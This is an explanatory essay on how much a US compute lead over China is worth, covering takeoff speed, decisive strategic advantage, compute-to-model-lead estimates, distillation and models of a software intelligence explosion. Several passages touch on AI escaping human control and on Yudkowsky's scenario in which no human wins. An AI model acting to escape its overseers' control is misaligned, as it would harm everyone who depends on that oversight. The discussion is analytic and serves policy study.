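# How the value of a frontier AI compute lead depends on takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

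## What is a compute lead, and what must be true for it to matter?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Companies such as Nvidia design these chips, and a small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make them. Developers use compute to train a model, which takes an enormous number of calculations over data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Defenders of these export controls mostly justify them as a way to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI.

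A compute lead means having more or better AI compute than a rival, and it is expressed as a ratio. A model lead is the time a rival needs to match the leader's best current models, and it is measured in months. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that with tighter controls America could have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and that the best American models are at least several months ahead today. There is no simple way to convert a compute ratio into months of model lead, because the result depends on how fast chips and methods improve and on how much the follower can copy, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

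Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human cognitive work about as well as people can. Definitions vary; the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, describes AGI as the point where AI could do every remote job. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

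Takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts weeks to about a year, and a slow one lasts several years or more. Timelines concern how long it will be until takeoff begins. Someone can have short timelines and still expect a slow takeoff, with AGI arriving within two years and superintelligence only decades later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that this kind of view is now common among people who worry little about AI. She adds that the forecasters with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes takeoff look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

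### Staying ahead, or keeping everyone below a line

A government may want control over chips to stay ahead of a rival, or to keep everyone, including its own companies, below a level of capability that seems too dangerous. Controlling compute is a convenient way to pursue either goal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: authorities can detect large computing facilities, deny chips to particular buyers, and count both chips and calculations, and only a few firms make the hardware.

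In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible" in some key technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). Washington had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. In the official text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he also promised computing infrastructure for American researchers and a welcome for foreign scientists. These measures serve the same aim, because the ratio of the leader's capacity to the rival's rises when the leader's grows as well as when the rival's shrinks.

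*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) aims for a common ceiling and plans a worldwide pause based on a compute threshold. The threshold is a number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a calculation. It becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can then build more capable models with the same number of operations.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the leader can use up to 10²⁷, and the rival can use up to 10²⁵. The leader has a hundred times as much compute as the rival, and the rival can't train the model. If better algorithms then cut the compute needed for any given result by a factor of ten for both, the leader still has a hundred times as much compute, but the dangerous model takes only 10²⁵ operations and the rival can build it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023)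 distinguishes the access effect, which puts an existing capability within reach of more actors, from the performance effect, which gives the leader a better model for the same investment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to improve a model while staying under a compute ceiling: distillation, letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The pause plan would lower its threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. For someone who only wants to stay ahead, these developments matter to the extent that they help the follower more than the leader. A general gain in efficiency need not do so, but distillation does, because only the follower has a stronger model to copy. A chip policy can therefore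 succeed at enforcing a ceiling but fail at preserving a lead, or the reverse. The value of a lead concerns the second aim.

### Where the ideas came from

The belief that a modest head start in AI could matter enormously predates modern AI chips. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The term "intelligence explosion" now means accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to feed on itself, but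 it gives no rate, so each step could take a day or ten years.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, tried to say what the rate would depend on. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is optimization power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Once AI does most of the work on itself, optimization power grows with the AI's own ability, so whether progress speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose doubling the AI's ability doubles the effort. If the next improvement is also twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed. If it is only one and a half times as hard, progress is a third faster, and the speedup compounds with each doubling.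 Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though his bands differ from those above. He used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries.

The same book introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. An actor can have such an advantage without using it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on that chapter, readers applied the definition to the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. The first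 conceded that it was hard to tell. Since the best-known candidate was still hard to judge almost seventy years later, nobody should be very confident about whether an AI lead would provide a decisive strategic advantage.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then changed what "slow" meant. His 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff in this sense is still an upheaval, but unlike in a fast takeoff, the upheaval comes before superintelligence, so Christiano described it as AI having a larger impact, sooner.

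Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, thought that wording was unfair. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between the two, he pointed out that "sooner" is true only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. Both descriptions are correct, because a slower takeoff must start earlier if the end date is fixed and finish later if the start date is fixed.

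Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would come just before superintelligence. Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to come first and to have nearly as much effect on the world, including on military power. Yudkowsky denied that similar technologies necessarily have similar effects. He estimated that chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers do. Neither was certain of his position. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

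If Christiano is right, a country a few months behind will have systems almost as powerful as the leader's when superintelligence arrives, and it will have had years of warning. If Yudkowsky is right, the same gap could leave it with systems that change little while the leader's transform the world. We might not be able to tell from economic statistics who is right until late, because Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth near its trend until the break comes.

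Cotra's own measure is closer to what strategists care about. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year once AI can do all of the scientists' thinking. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical side of AI production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will add modestly to research or only keep it from slowing down.

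A lead can be measured as a clock-time lead, which is the time the follower needs to catch up, or as an idea lead, which is the stock of advances that only the leader has. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. He puts that decade of progress at five or more factors of ten in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods). If five factors of ten were spread evenly over ten years, a six-month lead would give the leader about 1.8 times the follower's effective compute. If they were compressed into one year, the same six-month lead would give the leader about 300 times as much.

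### The five premises

Advocates of a lead usually present their case as one thought: superintelligence will be decisive, so we must get there first. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a critical essay, starts to take it apart by isolating one claim, namely that it is possible at all to build an AI that would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage. For a lead in compute the chain is longer:

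1. More compute gives better models.
2. Better models speed up AI research.
3. The leader's head start then lasts, or widens.
4. The head start becomes decisive power, or time to make the systems safe.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader before this happens, or will not.

Aschenbrenner's argument needs all five conditions to hold. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, and that the leader could use part of that lead to work on safety. The argument's weakest point, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges, is security. He estimates that algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and he expects China to steal them unless American labs become far more secure. If that happened, the lead would not last, regardless of who had more chips.

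Anthropic's argument relies on the claims about compute, research and durability. More chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the company thinks this could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It disagrees with Aschenbrenner about decisive power, because it expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. In that contest, it thinks, a lead still helps with safety. The argument of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends mainly on the claim that better models speed up research. Cotra cites the group's takeoff model as one in which AI ability climbs rapidly but smoothly.

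Each of the later links is disputed. Cotra's sceptics do not believe that automated research will change the pace of progress much. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, disputes the common objection that a lead would not last because followers stay close behind in a gradual takeoff and coalitions form against the leader. Christiano, commenting under KatjaGrace's post in 2014, saw little reason to think AI was exceptional as a source of decisive advantage unless its capabilities changed very fast. But he was considering a firm that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, and a superpower starts with a large share, so it needs a much smaller jump. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage,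 deny that rivals would do nothing.

The argument is less likely to hold than it seems, because all five premises must be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, conditional on the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 33%. At 50% each, that falls to about 3%. These numbers apply only to the large prize that depends on all five premises. If an early premise fails, a country with more compute can still use it for commerce, science and ordinary military purposes. The premises also affect one another. A faster takeoff makes it more likely that a lead of a few months is decisive and leaves rivals less time to respond, but the prospect of one gives them a stronger motive to respond before it starts.

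All five assume that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky mainly expected that the economy would grow at its usual few per cent and then everyone would die, with no human winner. On that view, arriving early is valuable only if the leader spends the time on keeping control, and a lead that just brings the dangerous moment forward is worse than no lead.

### What a lead would be worth in each case

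The two open questions that divide the possibilities most sharply are whether takeoff is fast or slow and whether anyone can attain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a decisive advantage does not require a fast takeoff, because an attacker only needs to exceed the defenders in an offensive capability that matters enough. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge may be enough. His example is an AI whose ability to engineer diseases exceeds humans' ability to defend against them, even though it is only moderately capable at logistics and production.

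Sotala's pandemic example applies imperfectly to states. He observes that nations avoid such weapons because a pandemic can spread back to them, a risk that an AI may not face. He adds that the attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards. A state would need an attack it can aim, such as disabling an opponent's computer networks while its own keep working. That capability is more specific than the one Sotala describes, but it does not require a fast takeoff, so slow takeoff with decisive advantage deserves its own cell.

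The table assumes that the remaining premises hold: compute yields better models, better models speed up research as much as each row implies, the lead lasts, and rivals do not stop the leader. It also assumes that the leader keeps control of its systems.

| | Decisive advantage attainable | Decisive advantage not attainable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fast takeoff** | A lead of months could be worth almost any price, provided the leader still holds it when takeoff begins. The leader can turn it into dominance or spend part of it on safety. | The leader holds a very large stock of new advances for a short time. The lead is worth some months of room for safety work, for strengthening defences and for bargaining, and then it fades. |
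| **Slow takeoff** | A few months are worth little by themselves. A lead is worth a great deal if the leader can sustain it for years, or can turn it into one capability that rivals cannot defend against. | A lead is worth what other technological leads are worth: income, influence over standards, better-equipped forces. A government can weigh it against the cost of export controls in the ordinary way. |

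## How much of a compute lead becomes a lead in AI models?

Estimates of the American compute lead over China range from about three to one to about sixteen to one, but the best American models are only about six to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. More compute seems to give better models, but a large compute lead yields only a small lead in models. The size of both leads depends heavily on what people choose to count.

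### Counting the chips

The lowest figure comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Harithas used data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, to project that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculations) and China 4.6 million. The American total consists of 13.3 million chips at AI developers and large cloud companies, plus about a million in smaller commercial data centres. The Chinese total consists of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips.

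The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what China can use. It also counts every chip equally, although the American ones are faster on average. Harithas notes that the gap in computing power is therefore wider than three to one.

Anthropic's paper cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans, which expects Huawei to produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages account for the speed of the chips, but they cover only one year's output from one company on each side. They omit the American chips that China already has and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's implied leads of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1 therefore shouldn't be taken as the ratio between the two countries. The 11-fold figure in Anthropic's paper does compare the countries, but it describes what would happen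 if Washington tightened its controls.

Most estimates put total US compute, adjusted for chip speed, at around ten times China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the compute researcher Lennart Heim, puts the ratio at roughly ten, though the shares in its chart (77% for the US and 12% for China) give a little over six. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also uses ten. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at roughly sixteen.

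Policy can change the ratio more than any of these differences in method. Astral Codex Ten cites projections from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, of how much compute the US and China would add during 2026. Without smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if the US government let Nvidia sell China its better chips, it would add only about twice as much.

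### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar answer by another method. It assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by May 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

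DeepSeek's own test results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind, because DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 Pro came close to the best American models on the public maths and science benchmarks. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's unpublished software test, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders mostly can't see. One likely reason is that developers train for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, about a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026, reports that many AI companies buy data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than the leading American models despite its scores. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable than DeepSeek's two because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. CAISI is also part of one of the competing governments, so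 it helps that Epoch, which is independent, reached a similar estimate.

A smaller figure that often appears in this debate is the gap between open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) and closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. This gap is different from China's lag, though the two are easy to confuse because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only through its own service, and Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too.

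The same gap in points can convert to different gaps in time. According to another Epoch AI data page, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months, not four. The estimates differ partly because companies release models in jumps. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was eight months behind if matched to GPT-5, or five if matched to Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 recommends drawing smooth lines through both countries' scores and measuring the distance between the lines, as CAISI does.

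Claims that the gap between American and Chinese models has nearly vanished mostly rest on percentages of a score. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* relays a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from one benchmark, on which DeepSeek's September model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index report found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Such ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. On the usual scale, a 39-point edge means that voters prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. This is a real but modest preference, and it doesn't show how many months behind the weaker model is. Some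 Chinese experts do estimate the lag in time and consider it short. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts it at two to three months.

By late November 2026, however, there were signs that the American lead might grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. The US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Z.ai had reportedly delayed a release for lack of chips, and American companies had made their models harder to distil. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

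But that index swings a lot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models on the index. A gap of six to eight months is a fair reading of 2026 as a whole, while the nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of rules that had only just come in.

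### Why a large ratio gives a small gap

Returns to compute diminish. Each equal step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Suppose both countries use equally good methods and their effective compute grows by the same factor every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by the ratio between them, so:

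lead in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold advantage is worth one year, and a hundredfold advantage is worth only two.

There are two published guesses at the exchange rate. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an IFP analysis in which a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give a 13-month lead if Chinese companies could not distil American models. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. The formula extends both to other ratios:

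| Compute ratio | Months of lead, if 16 times is worth 13 months | Months of lead, if 10 times is worth 12 to 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8–17 |
| 11 | 11 | 12–25 |
| 16 | 13 | 14–29 |

At either exchange rate, sixteen times the compute should put American models more than a year ahead. They are only about half that far ahead, so diminishing returns can't fully explain the shortfall.

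Comparisons of individual models show the same shortfall. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower on the index, which is worth about four more months at the frontier's usual pace. That puts Kimi about seven months behind, while the table gives at least thirteen. xAI got even less from its compute. It used about 120 times as much to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi, and Grok 4 scored only two points higher than Kimi. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so these comparisons are only rough illustrations of the shortfall.

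The rest of the explanation is that the follower copies the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves a lot of energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that trails by a few months knows which methods worked and can buy the same specialised training data for less. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. This agrees with IFP's finding that distillation recovers about half of the lead, but ChinaTalk draws on IFP's work, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

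Much of the copying doesn't require espionage. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project says a competitor can learn a lot by using a model, reading the papers about it, and hiring the people who made it. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Heim made the same point in an early interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, where he called new ideas compute multipliers. A method that halves the compute needed for a result is worth as much as doubling a company's stock of chips, and someone can learn it at a party in San Francisco.

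Distillation is more deliberate. Anthropic says that Chinese companies open thousands of accounts under false names and collect an American model's answers on a huge scale. The Korea Times reports that three US security agencies (the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused Chinese developers of this in a statement on 8 September 2026. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a distilled model looks much like one whose makers had good ideas of their own, so the estimate that distillation accounts for half of the lead is very uncertain.

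Chinese companies also train on American chips that smugglers bring into the country or that data centres elsewhere in Asia rent to them.

### One developer or a whole economy

A country needs only one company with enough chips to train a frontier model, so national totals may be the wrong thing to compare. This is the main argument of Harithas's CSIS paper. When he wrote it, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. He thought China could already build a cluster of that size and could probably keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million chips. If a single model takes millions of chips by 2030, he expects the approach of equipping one company to fail.

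The Chinese government has tried to pool the country's chips. A national network launched in 2022 was meant to reach 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), with 60% of it in a few hubs. Harithas estimates that five American developers alone had about 30 times the 300-exaflop target at the end of 2024. He suspects that the target may have been deliberately understated, and warns that China could hide a large cluster's electricity use within that of an aluminium smelter. Comparisons of released models would not reveal such a project.

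China's visible AI effort looks scattered. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies competing with three leading American ones. That may be good for Chinese industry, but it is close to the opposite of what CSIS expected.

Heim accepts that China can match a single training run but denies that this makes the controls a failure. In the RAND commentary, he compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new ones. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 5 to train its best model, while the rival has 10 in total. The rival can match that model by using half its compute, which leaves it 5 units for experiments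 and customers. The leader has 95 units left, so its tenfold advantage in total compute becomes a nineteenfold advantage in compute for everything else.

Heim argued in the interview that a chip shortage compounds, because fewer chips mean fewer experiments and fewer users, and fewer users bring in less data and less revenue for the next round of chips. He also compares AI systems in operation to employees, with ten times the compute supporting ten times as many. Revenue and investment figures in late 2026 were consistent with his account. China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did, according to 80,000 Hours, and Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the large American cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Cautious investors and a price war inside China could also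 explain part of these gaps.

A shortage of chips at home limits what Chinese companies earn from their models more than it limits how widely the models are used. Anyone with chips can run an open-weight model, so Chinese models can spread on other countries' hardware. VietnamPlus reports that in the thirty days to 7 October 2026, a DeepSeek model was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Heim had also expected China to match American models during 2025, and his argument that the ecosystem matters more than the best model was partly a response to that expected parity. On Epoch's index, China did not quite reach it.

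### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic thinks better policy could extend the US lead over China in AI models from several months to 12 to 24 months. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI systems with the intelligence of a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the scenario it hopes for, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls, cracked down on distillation and helped American companies sell AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States can negotiate with China from a position of strength, including over AI safety.

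In the scenario Anthropic fears, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap systems to poorer countries. The gap is already roughly a few months, so Anthropic is mostly warning against the current situation continuing. It also concedes that a lead in models is not enough. It names four areas of competition: the quality of the models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks model quality first but accepts that faster adoption could outweigh it.

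The case for a long lead rests on Anthropic's claim that a compute advantage compounds, which the company expects to happen faster as models help to build their successors. Comparisons between countries show little sign of this compounding yet. *Why America Wins* put the American compute advantage at five times in 2024, and 80,000 Hours put it at sixteen times in late 2026. These counts use different methods, but if the ratio did triple, the table's lower exchange rate implies that the lead in models should have grown by about five months. Instead, it stayed close to seven months throughout.

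Anthropic would answer that copying has hidden the effect. ChinaTalk's estimate partly supports this, since a lead of 13 to 14 months without any copying falls just inside Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. But that estimate excludes every way of learning from US labs, including blog posts and gossip, which no export rule can stop. The upper end of the range is harder to reach. At IFP's exchange rate, a 24-month lead would take about 170 times as much compute, and Anthropic hopes for 11 times. At Astral Codex Ten's most generous rate, 11 times is just about enough. Anthropic gives no calculation for its range. Twelve months looks like an ambitious but defensible target, while 24 depends on a compounding effect that nobody has yet measured between countries.

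Anthropic says the contest has no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with its talk of locking in a lead and of 2026 as a possible breakaway year. If there is no finish line, governments must keep renewing the lead and paying for the controls that sustain it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells models that compete directly with Chinese ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks. Each policy in the paper would help Anthropic's business, whether by keeping chips from its competitors, protecting its models from copying, or promoting American AI abroad. This is a reason to check the paper's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Astral Codex Ten and the AI Futures Project, which sell no models, also argue for tight chip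 controls.

### The smaller lead in *Why America Wins*

The AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind through 2028, in a scenario where America has five times as much compute. Its estimate differs from Anthropic's mainly because it compares the leading projects rather than the countries. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips and China had 15%, but no single company had more than about 15%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts gathering its chips into one national project in 2026, and that project ends up with 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. At the exchange rates in the table, that is worth a lead of roughly two to seven months.

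The group assumes that China pools its chips quickly and almost completely, that America hardly pools its chips at all, and that Washington continues to enforce its controls badly. It calls these assumptions conservative. If any is wrong, the American lead is larger. Gul describes a scattered Chinese industry, which suggests that the first assumption was too generous to China, at least by late 2026.

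The group doubts that Chinese talent could close the gap. Even if China had two to four times as many good researchers, they would need chips to test their ideas, and OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Cheap Chinese electricity also matters less than it seems, because a country needs chips before it can use the power. The group thinks anyone whose main aim is to beat China should put enforcing the chip controls above even national defence. It would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on rules, because it worries most about AI that escapes human control.

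The conclusion that America wins holds only for short timelines. The group thought that, with enforcement as weak as it was, China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, and that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking machines could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI research does not take off until the 2030s.

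## Can AI research feed on itself, or does it run short of compute?

Anthropic's hope of a 24-month lead and Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year both depend on AI doing much of the research that improves AI. A company would use its own chips to run many copies of its best model as automated researchers. They would find better ways to train and run models, so the same chips could support more researchers or more capable ones, who would find further improvements. If each round of improvements came faster than the last with no new chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

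Ideas get harder to find, which counteracts the feedback from AI improving AI research. Bostrom called this resistance to improvement recalcitrance. AI developers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore reject Good's view that full automation would certainly set off an intelligence explosion.

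### A model of the loop

Most work on this question starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A simple version is:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from each unit of compute. R is research input, the amount of research being done at a given time. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

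With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, R equals C × S, where C is the compute that runs the automated researchers, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = k × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates because better software makes software improve faster; otherwise, if λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

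The condition doesn't include C, so in this simple model a compute lead affects how fast an explosion goes but not whether one happens. That depends on the nature of AI research. With λ = 0.6, a company with ten times as many chips improves the same software about four times as fast, but the extra chips can't make a slowing process accelerate.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. The growth rate is then proportional to S^0.1, and each doubling of S takes 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before. The table adds a lower and a higher value of r. It assumes that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts three months, which is about two and a half times as fast as if efficiency tripled every year.

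| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Gain in software efficiency after one year | When the formula reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 87% longer | 5 times | never |
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 11 times | never |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 23 times | after 45 months |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | no limit | after just under 12 months |

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the last column only shows when some limit would have to stop the process.

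Over a single year, whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference. The starting speed matters more. If the first doubling took six weeks instead of three months, even an r of 0.8 would give a 66-fold gain within a year. For a very large explosion, r matters much more. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress is a 100,000-fold gain, or about 17 doublings. Fitting them into one year would require the first doubling to happen within five weeks if r is 1.2, but within nine days if r is 0.8.

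### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Two 2025 reports from the research group Forethought estimated r this way. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled and inputs grew in several fields, and put r between 1 and 4. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

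Under the table's assumptions, the values in Davidson and Houlden's range imply anything from no explosion to one that reaches its limits within a year. At their central value, the explosion would take almost four years to reach its limits, which is a slow takeoff by most definitions. It would be faster if automation gave research a much bigger initial boost than the table assumes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with others. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, with the language-model range (1.07 to 3.21) entirely above 1. The language-model estimate probably deserves the most weight because it comes closest to the systems in question. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07.

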